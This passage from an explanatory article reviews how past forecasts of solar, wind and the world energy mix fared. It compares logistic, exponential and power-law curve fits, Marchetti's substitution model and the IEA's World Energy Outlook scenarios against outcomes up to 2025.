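The two papers also disagreed about whether growth was slowing. Hansen and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in wind's growth rate. Rypdal replied that deviations from the trend last about four years, so two decades of data contain only about five independent observations, too few to establish a trend. Rypdal's statistical objection seems right, but wind's capacity growth did keep slowing, from 17% in 2015 to about 14% in 2025. Hansen and colleagues correctly expected this slowdown, but they were wrong about the level wind would reach.

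They suggested reasons for saturation, such as the end of subsidies and falling midday prices, but said they could not tell from their data which of these applied. They included none of these in the calculation, so the ceiling came entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. Cheaper panels and supportive policies raised growth after 2015, but Rypdal's method found no ceiling for solar in nearly the same data. So at least for solar, most of the error came from the curve and the way it was fitted, rather than from later events.

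### Projections of continued exponential growth

Other forecasters assumed that solar would keep growing at its past rate. In 2008 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that solar power was doubling every two years and would meet all the world's energy needs in about 20 years. Capacity was growing even faster at the time. Doubling every two years from 9.2 GW at the end of 2007 gives about 4,700 GW at the end of 2025, roughly twice the actual figure, which is fairly good for an 18-year extrapolation.

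The claim about meeting all energy needs is much further off, mainly because of an error in the starting point or the target rather than in the assumed exponential growth. Even ten doublings from 9.2 GW would give only about 9,400 GW. At 2025 output per gigawatt, that capacity would generate about 12,000 TWh a year, less than 40% of the electricity the world used in 2025, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy.

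Tony Seba, an entrepreneur who writes about technological disruption, made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Clean Disruption of Energy and Transportation*. He argued that solar could supply all the world's energy by 2030 if it kept growing exponentially. Capacity had grown by about 43% a year from 2000 to 2013. At that rate, it would have reached about 10,400 GW by the end of 2025, more than four times the actual figure. Even if solar generation grew by 30% a year until 2030, it would reach only about 10,300 TWh, a third of the electricity used in 2025.

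Doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, so Kurzweil and Seba used almost the same rate. Seba's line overshoots more because it starts in 2013, after a boom had lifted capacity to almost twice what steady doubling every two years would have produced. Much of that boom was in Europe, where generous subsidies helped capacity rise from 18 GW in 2009 to 71 GW in 2012. Governments then cut the subsidies, and Europe added only 26 GW in the next three years.

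Policy caused both the solar boom and the pause that followed, and forecasters went wrong by fitting curves that projected these temporary effects as permanent. An exponential fitted through the boom was too steep, and in a logistic fitted in 2015, the pause appeared as the start of saturation.

### Solar overtaking wind

Rypdal also projected that solar generation would pass wind before 2030 if both continued their exponential trends from 1997 to 2016. The fitted growth rates were 0.35 a year for solar and 0.23 for wind, equivalent to annual increases of about 42% and 26%.

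Rypdal preferred a power law, in which growth continues without a ceiling but the percentage rate keeps falling:

y(t) = p · (t + t₀)^q

Here t is the number of years since the start of the fitted data, and p, t₀ and q are fitted constants. The growth rate, q/(t + t₀), falls over time. With q at about 2.7 for solar and 2.0 for wind, solar would pass wind around 2034. In REmap, an IRENA scenario that limits global warming to two degrees, solar would pass wind just after 2050.

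Solar generation passed wind in 2025, by 63 TWh, according to Fulghum and colleagues. The exponential trends came closest to predicting this date, although both were much too steep. Between 2015 and 2025, capacity grew at an average rate of 0.23 a year for solar and 0.11 for wind, each about 0.12 below the fitted rate for generation. The timing of a crossover depends on the difference between the two rates, which was nearly the same as in the fits. An accurate crossover date is therefore weak evidence that the underlying curves are accurate. Rypdal took the exponentials' enormous values for the 2030s as a sign that exponential growth would soon end.

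The power law did well for wind and badly for solar. Rypdal fitted it to solar data starting in 2008, and with q at 2.7 it allows growth of at most 18% in 2025, whatever the value of t₀. Solar generation grew by 30% that year, its fastest rate in eight years. For wind the limit is 12%, and Lempriere (2026) reports growth of 8.2% in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*. Part of the power law's appeal was that it agreed with the two-degree scenarios of the IEA and IRENA. For solar this agreement gave the fit little support, because the REmap scenario put the crossover even later.

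### Why exponentials suited solar better than wind

Hansen and colleagues fitted exponential curves too, before rejecting them in favour of the logistic. Extending both sets of curves to 2025, using the middle of each published range, gives a direct comparison:

| Source | Logistic (GW) | Exponential (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | about 355 | about 6,200 | 2,392 |
| Wind | about 700 | about 2,900 | 1,291 |

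The actual figures for both solar and wind fell between the two curves. For solar, the exponential was closer, but still too high by a factor of 2.6, while the logistic was too low by a factor of almost seven. For wind, the logistic was slightly closer, too low by a factor of 1.8, while the exponential was too high by a factor of 2.2.

Extending the latest growth rate instead of a long average makes the advantage clearer. Solar capacity grew by 29% in 2015, and ten more years at that rate would have given about 2,840 GW, 19% above the actual figure. Wind capacity grew by 17%, and the same calculation gives about 2,090 GW, 62% too high. A constant rate was a reasonable description of solar but not of wind, because solar's percentage growth in 2025 was close to its 2015 level and wind's had fallen.

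The reason solar kept its pace is harder to establish. Solar panels are small, standardized factory products, and their steep fall in price opened new markets as fast as the old ones filled up. Wind turbines are large, need windy sites and meet more local opposition. National policy also strongly affects both. According to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, China installed close to two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity that year and three-quarters of the world's new wind capacity. A policy change in China could therefore change either curve, and no one could predict it from past growth rates.

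### How far and how fast earlier technologies grew

An analyst can also look at how earlier technologies grew, instead of extending one technology's curve. In *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012) fitted logistic curves to eight technologies: oil refineries, coal, gas and nuclear power, Danish wind power, jet aircraft, cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs. They counted all capacity ever installed, including capacity since retired. For each curve, they measured the time taken to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. They also took the ceiling itself, divided by world or regional energy use at the curve's midpoint to allow for the growth of the energy system.

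Technologies that grew larger also took longer, as one would expect, but the relationship was surprisingly regular. In the regions where each technology first spread, it was

K = 25.74 · exp(0.15 · Δt)

where K is the adjusted ceiling and Δt the duration in years. The equation accounts for 84% of the variation among the eight. Ten more years of growth go with a ceiling about 4.5 times as high. Worldwide, the durations ran from 19 years for nuclear power to 64 for cars.

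Wilson and colleagues then did the same with eight scenarios up to 2100, some with strict climate targets, from MESSAGE, an energy model developed at IIASA. Low-carbon technologies generally took longer to reach a given size than the historical pattern would suggest, although the researchers had expected unusually fast growth. Nuclear power, for example, took more than 85 years in every scenario. A second model, REMIND, gave broadly similar results.

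One possible reason is that modellers limit how fast each technology can expand, to prevent small changes in cost from making the model switch abruptly from one source to another. Limits that are sensible for a decade may be too tight over a century. But the authors are cautious, and the gap shrinks when they compare the scenarios only with past power plants. The nuclear comparison also needs care, because the historical growth phase of 19 years was short partly as a result of countries halting reactor construction, and so doesn't reflect only how fast nuclear power could expand.

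The pattern is of limited use for forecasting solar. In *Growth dynamics of energy technologies*, an earlier version of the work, Wilson (2010) explains that a technology was included only if its data had reached 60% of the fitted ceiling. That excluded solar everywhere and wind everywhere except Denmark. The sample therefore consists of technologies that succeeded and then matured, and Wilson warns against using it to predict how fast a particular technology will grow.

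In the historical data, fast growth goes with a low ceiling. If solar did follow this pattern, its speed would suggest a low ceiling too. The logistic curves drawn earlier for solar's share take 17 to 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of their ceilings, about as fast as nuclear power, although the measures differ and the comparison is rough. However, Wilson and colleagues point out that standardized, mass-produced technologies with short lifetimes might be expected to grow further in the same time.

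Under a more specific rule that Kramer and Haigh proposed in 2009, a new energy technology grows by about 26% a year for two decades until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy, then grows linearly, with roughly equal additions each year. Wind has largely followed this pattern. It now supplies about 1.6% of primary energy by the physical content method, and its largest yearly addition was in 2021. Solar's growth over the past decade matched the first half of the rule, but after solar passed 1% in about 2023, its yearly additions nearly doubled over the next two years instead of levelling off.

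## Projecting the whole energy mix by logistic substitution

An analyst who fits a separate curve to each energy source has to guess a ceiling for each one, and the shares may not add up to 100%. In the 1970s Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at IIASA, tried to avoid both problems by treating wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as competitors for a single market. In this model a source stops growing because newer sources take market share from it. Their growth determines how high it peaks, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a ceiling.

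### One product replacing another

Marchetti started from a model that J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry of General Electric published in 1970. They assumed that once a new product has taken a few percent of a market from an old one, it will go on to take the rest along a logistic curve. If f is the new product's share, the old product has 1 − f, and

ln(f/(1 − f)) = αt + β

This is the straight-line form of the logistic curve with the ceiling fixed at 100%. Only two constants remain, α for the speed of the takeover and β for its timing. Fisher and Pry found that such lines closely fit replacements in steelmaking, paint and turpentine.

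Solar's share of world electricity between 2015 and 2025, for example, gives an α of 0.218 a year. Extending that line takes solar to half of all electricity in about 2036, but this assumes that solar will eventually replace every other source.

### Extending the model to many sources

Three or more sources can't all follow straight lines of this kind, because their shares would soon stop adding up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, got round this by letting one source at a time leave its line. Their procedure has five steps:

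1. List the sources in the order in which they entered the market.
2. Plot ln(f/(1 − f)) for each source over a historical period and fit a straight line. The slope is positive for a growing source and negative for a declining one.
3. Find the oldest source that is still growing. Take it off its line and give it whatever share the others leave.
4. Follow this source's own value of ln(f/(1 − f)), called y, as it rises, peaks and turns down. Its saturation phase ends when the ratio y″/y′ (the curvature of its path divided by the slope) reaches a minimum. From then on it declines along a new straight line, which starts with the level and slope that y had at that moment.
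5. Give the remainder to the next-oldest source and repeat.

The rule in step 4 picks out the moment when the path is closest to a straight line. Just after the peak, the slope is near zero, so the ratio is very large. The ratio falls as the path straightens, and can rise again when still newer sources begin to take market share. Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose the rule because it had worked for several past substitutions.

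Suppose an old source declines with a slope of −0.05 a year, a new source grows with a slope of 0.05, and a middle source takes the remainder:

| Year | Old source | Middle source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 65.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 73.9% | 12.5% |
| 40 | 5.5% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| 60 | 2.1% | 46.5% | 51.4% |

The middle source peaks at about 74%, although nobody set a ceiling for it. In the world projections, the peaks were 60% to 70%.

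Once the lines are in place, the projection depends only on time, not on prices, fuel reserves or policies. The procedure also assumes that newcomers have no effect on sources already in decline. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic nearly doubled the growth rate of nuclear power, gas lost share, oil's share changed slightly and coal's did not change. They called this result refreshing, if unexpected, but coal's unchanged share follows directly from the assumption.

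### The evidence in 1979

Marchetti and Nakicenovic applied the model to about 300 cases and reported consistently good fits. The cases were far from independent, since they came from 60 datasets and included both OECD Europe and several of its member countries. The fits also involved some judgement. For British gas, they used only data after 1969, when growth had slowed. The French data fitted the model if one "cancelled" the five years of the Second World War.

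Their best evidence was a hindcast, in which they fitted the lines to world data from 1900 to 1920 alone and compared them with later data. After 50 years, which included a depression and a world war, the largest error they reported was about 7 percentage points, for gas. They concluded that the system reabsorbs all disturbances, as though it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". The result was impressive, although they had developed the model's rules while looking at this kind of history.

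They also warned that new sources often grow unusually fast at first, while outside money supports them, and slow down once they have 2% or 3% of the market. Gas sometimes kept up its early pace until it had 10%. An analyst who fits a line before this slowdown will project too much growth. The model also can't predict when a new source will appear. Nuclear power had too short a history to give a reliable slope, so they assumed a deliberately cautious 6% share in 2000. They described their projections as exploratory.

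Even so, they drew three conclusions that contradicted most forecasts of the time. Coal would decline fairly quickly, and over the next 50 years gas would become very important while solar, geothermal and fusion energy remained negligible. They did not expect fuel reserves to change this, since oil had displaced coal while coal was still abundant. They also doubted that the oil price rises after 1973 were large enough to change the rates of substitution.

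### The outcome in 2000 and 2025

Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy Scenarios: Toward a New Energy Paradigm*, compared the projected and actual shares at the end of the twentieth century. The last column updates the comparison with figures from the Energy Institute.

| Source | Projected for 2000 | Actual, around 2000 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | about 37% | 33.5% |
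| Gas | 52% | about 25% | 25.1% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% | 27.7% |

The projection for gas was 27 percentage points too high after about 25 years, nearly four times the largest error in the hindcast after 50 years. Gas and coal are no closer to the projection after another 25 years. Marchetti and Nakicenovic did not include hydropower or modern renewables. Leaving those sources out of the 2025 figures too raises coal's share to 30% and gas's only to 27%.

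The national projections were worse, as the 2025 data show:

| Country | Projection | Shares of energy supply in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Oil virtually gone by 2000 | Oil 42% (united Germany) |
| Netherlands | Coal gone by 1980, oil by 1990 | Coal 6%, oil 53% |
| Belgium | Oil gone by about 1990 | Oil 54% |
| Japan | Oil gone by about 2030 | Oil 40% |
| United States | Gas the leading source for 50 years | Gas 35%, oil 39% |

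Marchetti and Nakicenovic noticed the difficulty themselves. They found the projected end of oil in Belgium "a bit hard to swallow" and asked what cars would run on in 1995, suggesting methanol. The model could not account for this question because it treats oil in a car engine and gas in a boiler as competitors for the same customer.

Their assumption for nuclear power turned out much better. They took the 88 GW installed in 1977 to be 2% of world energy. If energy use grew by 2% to 3% a year, their assumed 6% share in 2000 would have required roughly 420 to 520 GW, much closer to the actual 350 GW than the IAEA's 1975 reference case was. However, the 6% did not come from a fitted line, so this result supports their caution rather than the model.

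### Why the pattern broke

In 2000 the energy historian Vaclav Smil argued that Marchetti had been wrong to think that nothing could influence the system. As Devezas and colleagues report, he held that many forces began to reshape it after 1973, and that energy sources' shares then stayed largely stable instead of following the earlier pattern of substitution. The causes he suggested included the worldwide return of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and unexpectedly large efficiency gains in China.

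The oil shocks had a large effect. World oil use grew by 7.8% a year before 1973, according to the Energy Institute. Growth then slowed to 2.2%, and after a second shock in 1979 consumption fell and took ten years to recover. But the model already projected that oil would lose share, so a weaker oil market doesn't by itself contradict it. The larger problem for the model is that gas did not take over from oil and coal as projected.

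China's coal boom explains only part of this. China used 56% of the world's coal in 2025, and in the rest of the world coal supplied only 17% of energy, much closer to the projected decline. But gas supplied only 31% of energy outside China, still far below 52%.

Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, dates the first departures of coal and gas from their logistic trend lines to the mid-1960s, so the events of 1973 cannot explain them. Modis also recalls Fisher and Pry's warning that substitutions can stop early because part of the market is "locked". Oil in road transport looks like a good example of such a market.

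Supporters of the model long expected the deviations to disappear, as one had before, when US oil use rose above the model's line during the Depression and returned to it after about 20 years. IIASA researchers were still publishing the original picture in 2002. But each source's share of world energy had been nearly flat since the mid-1980s, and a model that allows disturbances of any length can't be proved wrong. Even Modis now calls the original version "unquestionably no longer valid".

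### Counting efficiency as an energy source

Devezas and colleagues tried to save the model by changing the list of competing energy sources. They merged oil and gas into one source, on the grounds that the two come from similar places and often from the same companies. They also added energy efficiency as a separate source, arguing that better windows or engines compete with fuel for the same investment.

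To calculate efficiency's share, they divide each fossil fuel's share by the growth in economic output per unit of energy since 1960, and credit the difference to efficiency. If output per unit of energy has grown 1.5-fold, a fuel with 45% of the market drops to 30% and efficiency gets the other 15%. They estimate that the world's output per unit of energy rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000. Applying that figure to the actual shares around 2000 would cut oil and gas from 62% to 43% and coal from 25% to 17%, leaving efficiency with 27%. Fossil fuel shares that had been flat would then be falling, consistent with continuing substitution.

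The idea that efficiency displaces fuel is reasonable, but the calculation has weaknesses. It excludes efficiency gains before 1960, which the authors defend by noting that output per unit of energy had been fairly constant for some decades. The measure also rises when economies shift from industry to services, even if no machine becomes more efficient. The authors argue that such shifts cancel out worldwide because factories only move between countries, but the Energy Institute reports that services have grown as a share of the world economy. The paper was published in 2008, but its fitted data run to 2020 because they include official US projections of nearly constant fuel shares and efficiency gains of 2% a year.

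The revised model can still be tested because it includes dates. In a related extrapolation, which also corrected fossil fuels for efficiency, renewables and nuclear power were projected to reach 30% of the mix in 2014 and 40% in 2030, which implies about 37% in 2025. World output grew by 2.7% a year in the decade to 2025 and energy supply by 1.4%, so output per unit of energy rose by about 1.3% a year. If it rose at that rate throughout the period since 2000, it is now about twice its 1970 level. Halving the fossil shares to correct for this gives renewables and nuclear 24% of the 2025 mix under the physical content method, or 34% under the older substitution method. The first figure is clearly below the projected 37% and the second is fairly close, so the projection's accuracy depends on which accounting method is used.

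The ratio of oil and gas to coal is a cleaner test because the efficiency correction cancels out and the accounting rules for renewables don't affect it. Devezas and colleagues put the ratio at about 2.6 and expected it to rise slightly, to 3. By 2025 it had fallen to 2.1.

### Two refits three years apart

Modis kept the substitution model but refitted it to data from 1965 onwards, first with data up to 2017 and then with data up to 2020. The first refit is part of *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, which originally appeared in a journal in 2019. The two give very different pictures of renewables (excluding hydropower):

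| | Data to 2017 | Data to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables take share from | Nuclear power only | Coal and oil |
| Renewables pass nuclear power | Late 2030s | By 2022 |
| Coal and oil | Coal slowly gains on oil | Together they fall to 30% by 2050 |
| Mid-century mix | Coal, oil and gas still dominate | Gas 31%, renewables 28%, solar alone 26% |

The projected crossover between renewables and nuclear power moved by at least 15 years when Modis updated the projection with three more years of data. Part of the change came about because the publisher had restated the data in different units, which Modis says made a significant difference. Modis also combined coal and oil into a single competitor because both are heavy polluters that are losing share.

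How the fuels are grouped matters a good deal. Marchetti and Nakicenovic kept the three fossil fuels separate, Devezas and colleagues combined oil with gas, and Modis combined oil with coal. Each grouping produced fairly regular lines for some period. Three fuels can be grouped in five ways, and researchers who choose among them after seeing the data have a good chance of finding one that looks regular.

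The later refit has done well so far on wind and solar. The table compares its projections for 2025 with the outcome, after dividing the output of the four non-fossil sources by 0.4 to match the substitution method used in the data Modis had:

| Source | Projected for 2025 (exajoules) | Outcome (exajoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 175 | 201 |
| Coal | 157 | 166 |
| Gas | 160 | 151 |
| Hydropower | 42 | 40 |
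| Nuclear | 27 | 25 |
| Solar | 26 | 25 |
| Wind | 24 | 24 |

Modis also expected solar to pass wind shortly after 2024, and it did so in 2025. The error was in coal and oil, whose combined use was projected to have begun falling by now but instead reached a record, 11% above the projection. The pandemic may have contributed to the error, since the projection for coal and oil is based on data from 2012 to 2020, and oil use dropped sharply in 2020.

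Five years is a short horizon, though, and the projection for 2050 depends heavily on this same line. Modis calculates the future share of renewables as what remains after the other sources, so if coal and oil decline more slowly than projected, renewables get less. Solar could also grow faster than projected, since the projection assumes its growth slows to about 15% a year between 2025 and 2030, half the 2025 rate.

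Other logistic models of the energy mix disagree just as much. *Energy Forecasts*, a review on a University of Denver website, describes one by Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996) that projects nuclear power supplying about 30% of world energy in 2050, even after they lowered their assumptions about its competitiveness. Modis's later refit projects 4%.

### The slow pace of world transitions

Marchetti and Nakicenovic were right about how slowly the world's energy mix changes. They estimated that a new source takes about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of world energy, which corresponds to an α of ln(99)/100, or 0.046 a year. They also expected solar energy to be negligible for 50 years, which was nearly correct. In 2025, 46 years later, solar supplied 1.7% of primary energy by the physical content method, or about 4% by the substitution method.

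Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, recalls that the energy analyst Amory Lovins predicted in 1976 that small-scale renewables would supply about 30% of US energy by 2000, but they supplied only a tenth of the predicted amount. Smil distrusts long-range forecasts of any kind, but agrees with Marchetti and Nakicenovic that a new source needs many decades to become a major one.

The transitions among fossil fuels were slower than even their model implied. The model's largest errors came from overestimating how quickly gas would replace coal and oil. Fossil fuels as a group supplied 91% of world energy in 1986, according to Evans and Nam, and their share has fallen by less than five points since.

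The 100-year figure applies to world primary energy, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic found much faster change in smaller systems. Oil's rise in West Germany had a time constant of about 25 years, and they expected nuclear power to take over the country's electricity supply with a time constant of about 20 years. Solar's share of world electricity is growing at a rate that would take it from 1% to 50% in 21 years, which is not unusual by their standards.

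Solar's share of primary energy is harder to reconcile with their estimate. Its α between 2015 and 2025 was about 0.23, five times the rate they considered normal for the world. They would probably have attributed this to the fast early growth often seen in new sources, and expected a slowdown once solar had 2% or 3% of the market. At its recent pace, solar will reach 3% by about 2028. If it then slows to their normal rate, it will take several more decades to supply half of the world's energy. If it doesn't slow down, their strongest remaining claim will be in doubt, although, judging by gas, the slowdown could come as late as a 10% share.

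## Scenario models and their record on solar and wind

Marchetti's projections depended only on time. Energy models include other factors, such as prices, policies and limits on construction. This should help when those factors change, but the analyst has to supply a figure for each one, often decades ahead.

### How a model produces an energy mix

The analyst first assumes rates of population and economic growth, and uses them to estimate how much heating, transport and industrial production people will want. Assumptions about the efficiency of cars, boilers and factories convert this into demand for electricity and fuels. The analyst then lists the technologies that could meet this demand, with the present and future cost of each and a limit on how fast it can expand, and adds policies such as carbon prices, subsidies, targets or bans. The model selects a mix of technologies for the first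 period, carries the surviving plants into the next, and repeats this until the final year.

Many models pick the cheapest mix that meets demand. In its simplest form, the calculation is

minimize Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ = D and xᵢ ≤ mᵢ

where xᵢ is the output of source i, cᵢ its cost per unit, mᵢ the most it can supply and D total demand.

Suppose a country needs 100 TWh of electricity. Solar costs $40 per megawatt-hour but can supply at most 15 TWh, while gas at $60 and coal at $61 could each supply everything. The cheapest mix is 15 TWh of solar and 85 TWh of gas. If coal becomes 2% cheaper, it replaces all the gas. If solar's price halves, the mix stays the same, because the projection for solar is already equal to the limit the analyst set.

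Simulation models make the abrupt switch more gradual by dividing new investment among several sources and giving the cheaper ones more of it. The IEA builds its scenarios with its own Global Energy and Climate Model, which is far more detailed than this example but needs the same kinds of input.

### The scenarios of the World Energy Outlook

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* (WEO) appears every year, and other modellers often use it as a reference. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes the three main scenarios of the latest edition:

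- The Current Policies Scenario counts only policies that are already law or in force.
- The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. It leaves out pledges that have no firm policy behind them.
- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario is normative. It starts from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100 and works backwards to what would have to happen.

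The Stated Policies Scenario succeeded the New Policies Scenario, the IEA's central scenario in the 2010s. The IEA had dropped the Current Policies Scenario but brought it back in 2025 after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's article *IEA*.

Critics say the restored scenario is more pessimistic than the business-as-usual case it sounds like. Evans points out that it in effect assumes governments everywhere abandon their stated plans. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook* adds that it assumes technological progress stalls. In the 2025 edition, it leads to about 2.9°C of warming, compared with about 2.5°C under stated policies. The same edition left out a fourth scenario, in which countries meet all their climate pledges, because several large economies had not yet submitted new pledges.

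### Flat solar additions from a higher base each year

The best-known check of the WEO is a chart by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. It compares actual yearly solar additions with the projections in the outlooks from 13 of the 16 years up to 2017. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes Hoekstra's conclusion that every time, "the WEO has assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

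The actual additions form a steep curve, and the projections branch off it as nearly horizontal lines. Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* explains that each new edition started from the latest figure but again projected little or no growth in additions.

If additions stay flat, total capacity grows in a straight line. On a logistic curve, additions are roughly flat only around the midpoint, so each edition in effect placed solar at that midpoint in the year of publication. Early logistic fits tend to have the same error, although the IEA used a very different method.

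The table shows some later projections. For comparison, the world added 97 GW in 2017 and 605 GW in 2025 by the IEA's own count.

| Edition | Scenario | Projected solar additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New Policies | Falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 |
| 2022 | Net Zero | Peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040 |
| 2025 | Current Policies | Averaging about 540 GW a year to 2035 |
| 2025 | Stated Policies | Averaging about 650 GW a year to 2035 |

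The 2018 figure comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Even if annual additions had stayed at 97 GW instead of falling, the world would have added 776 GW in the eight years to 2025. It added about 1,710 GW in the last three of those years, according to industry figures in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

Felix Creutzig and co-authors measured the earlier record as annual growth rates in a 2017 study in *Nature Energy*. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA's projections for 1998 to 2010 had solar capacity growing by 16% to 32% a year, but it actually grew by an average of 38%. Over ten years, growth of 19% a year, which is within the projected range, multiplies capacity by 5.7, while 38% multiplies it by 25.

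*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a 2025 paper by Gabriel Lopez and co-authors at LUT University in Finland, is the longest of the retrospective studies, covering every edition of the outlook from 1993 to 2022. In a summary for pv magazine, Lopez and LUT colleagues Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer report that the outlooks largely underestimated the growth of wind and especially solar throughout that period.

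They also found that solar exceeded projections meant to be ambitious. Solar construction in the 2022 net-zero scenario peaks at 657 GW a year, and the world came close to that rate in 2025, 15 years early. The IEA's figure of 605 GW, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), is 8% below the peak and is probably the fairest comparison. Ember's 647 GW is 2% below it, and the 664 GW counted by the trade association SolarPower Europe is slightly above it. Such counts can differ because some use AC ratings and others DC, and also, according to IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026), because some include panels that have been installed but not yet commissioned.

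The net-zero scenario projects more solar growth than this comparison suggests. It has 15,500 GW of solar capacity in 2050, generating about 27,000 TWh, nearly ten times the 2025 output. But the world had about 3,000 GW at the start of 2026, so repeating the 2025 additions every year would reach that total by about 2046, before allowing for panels that wear out. Lopez and colleagues consider the scenario far too low because their own modelling has 63,400 GW in 2050, a figure as untested as the IEA's. Reaching it would take additions averaging about 2,400 GW a year, four times the current rate.

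The 2025 edition again projects that solar additions will stall, this time at around the 2024 level under current policies. pv magazine reports that this is largely because more solar is difficult to integrate into grids. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives average additions of 540 to 650 GW a year across the two policy scenarios. Both averages are within about a tenth of what the world added in 2025.

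Projections of flat solar additions may be closer to the truth this time, at least for a while. Yearly additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) forecasts a decline in 2026, which would be the first in over 20 years, and renewed growth from 2027. However, an analyst who projects flat additions every year will be right whenever growth pauses, so a weak 2026 would be little evidence that the method has improved.

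The outlooks' projections were more accurate for wind than for solar. Global wind additions fell from a record 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017, so a projection that held additions at their 2015 level would have been too high. Additions have since recovered, reaching 167 GW in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2015 record.

### Testing the explanations

The most common explanation is that the models used outdated costs. Solar modules became about 23% cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity, and Creutzig argues that many models did not reflect this properly and were too optimistic about the costs of alternatives. Creutzig and co-authors tested this by updating the REMIND model with solar's observed growth and costs, and with revised assumptions about future cost declines. Solar then supplied 30% to 50% of global electricity in 2050, depending on how low its cost could eventually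 go. In an earlier comparison of scenarios that kept warming below 2°C, it supplied 5% to 17%, or 8 to 35 exajoules. Solar generated 10 exajoules in 2025, so it has already passed the bottom of the earlier range for 2050.

The experiment shows that cost assumptions can make a large difference, but they can't fully explain the flat projections in the WEO. In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, a defence of its projections written after the 2018 edition, the IEA noted that solar costs had dropped by about two-thirds in five years and expected them to keep falling, yet it still projected no growth in additions.

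The IEA reasoned that solar power becomes less valuable as its share grows. In its simulations for India, new solar became cheaper than coal power by 2025 but lost competitiveness after 2030, once its share had passed 10% and its midday output had lost value. This effect is real and can be expected to slow growth at some point, but it was a poor reason to expect additions to stop growing in 2018, when solar supplied only about 2% of the world's electricity.

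Growth limits built into the model could produce flat additions even with accurate costs, as in the example above. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey suspects, based on its output, that the IEA's model contains such limits. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, he says that most energy models do, and recalls finding three layers of them in a US government model, where they held back wind power even under high carbon taxes. He also sees a problem with this explanation, because the limits would have to start binding in the first year of every scenario, although they had evidently not held back growth until then.

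Lopez and colleagues' investigation of the IEA's model suggests that it includes only utility-scale batteries, and leaves out home batteries and electric cars that feed power back to the grid. They also think it makes too little use of solar electricity to produce hydrogen and synthetic fuels. With less storage and less flexible demand, a model will project less solar. But these gaps matter most at high shares of solar, so they help explain the peak in the net-zero scenario better than the flat projections of the 2000s.

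The explanation closest to the IEA's own account is that its scenarios count only existing or planned policy. The IEA described policy as the main driver of solar growth, and calculated that the targets of the US, the EU, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year. But governments keep revising their targets. China raised its 2020 solar target from 1.8 GW in 2008 to 105 GW by the end of 2016, and officials later discussed 210 GW. This was partly because panels had become cheaper, which was partly a result of the earlier policies. A scenario that holds policy fixed leaves out this feedback and will be too low for as long as the feedback continues.

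Governments can also withdraw support for renewables. After the US removed tax credits for wind and solar, the 2025 edition's projection of US renewable capacity in 2035 was 30% lower than the previous year's, according to IISD.

Normative scenarios assume whatever policies their goal requires, but they were too low for solar as well. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* plots data that Lopez and colleagues compiled, and actual solar additions far exceed these scenarios. The policy rule must therefore be only part of the explanation.

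Koomey also finds the IEA's reasoning inconsistent. If policy caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should allow that growth to continue. And if the world did add 100 GW a year for two decades, capacity would grow from about 400 GW to 2,400 GW. At the historical rate of cost decline, this would roughly halve the cost of panels, so it is hard to see why sales would stay flat.

### Institutional bias and the Greenpeace scenarios

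Some critics suggest that the IEA's interests may explain its projections. In *The gravity of status quo*, Mohn (2020) argues that the WEO favours fossil fuels. The bias could be accidental, arising from professional conservatism or the long life of existing plants, but Mohn says it would also fit the interests of the IEA's member countries and the agency's close ties to the oil industry. Hoekstra doubts that the energy industry manipulated the projections.

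According to Creutzig, the most optimistic scenarios available from 2007 to 2010 came from Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, and even these were too low. They projected that solar's annual growth would start high and then fall to between 24% and 32%. Actual capacity grew tenfold between 2010 and 2017, or 39% a year. At 28% a year, the middle of Greenpeace's range, it would have grown less than sixfold over those seven years.

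Growth has since slowed to about the rate Greenpeace expected. Solar capacity grew by an average of 26% a year between 2015 and 2025. Greenpeace expected the slowdown several years too early, and the IEA made the same mistake by a much larger margin. Since Greenpeace's projection was too low even though it had strong reasons to be optimistic, hostility to solar can't be the main cause of the error, though it could explain some of the difference between the two organizations' projections.

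### Total demand, coal, nuclear power and carbon capture

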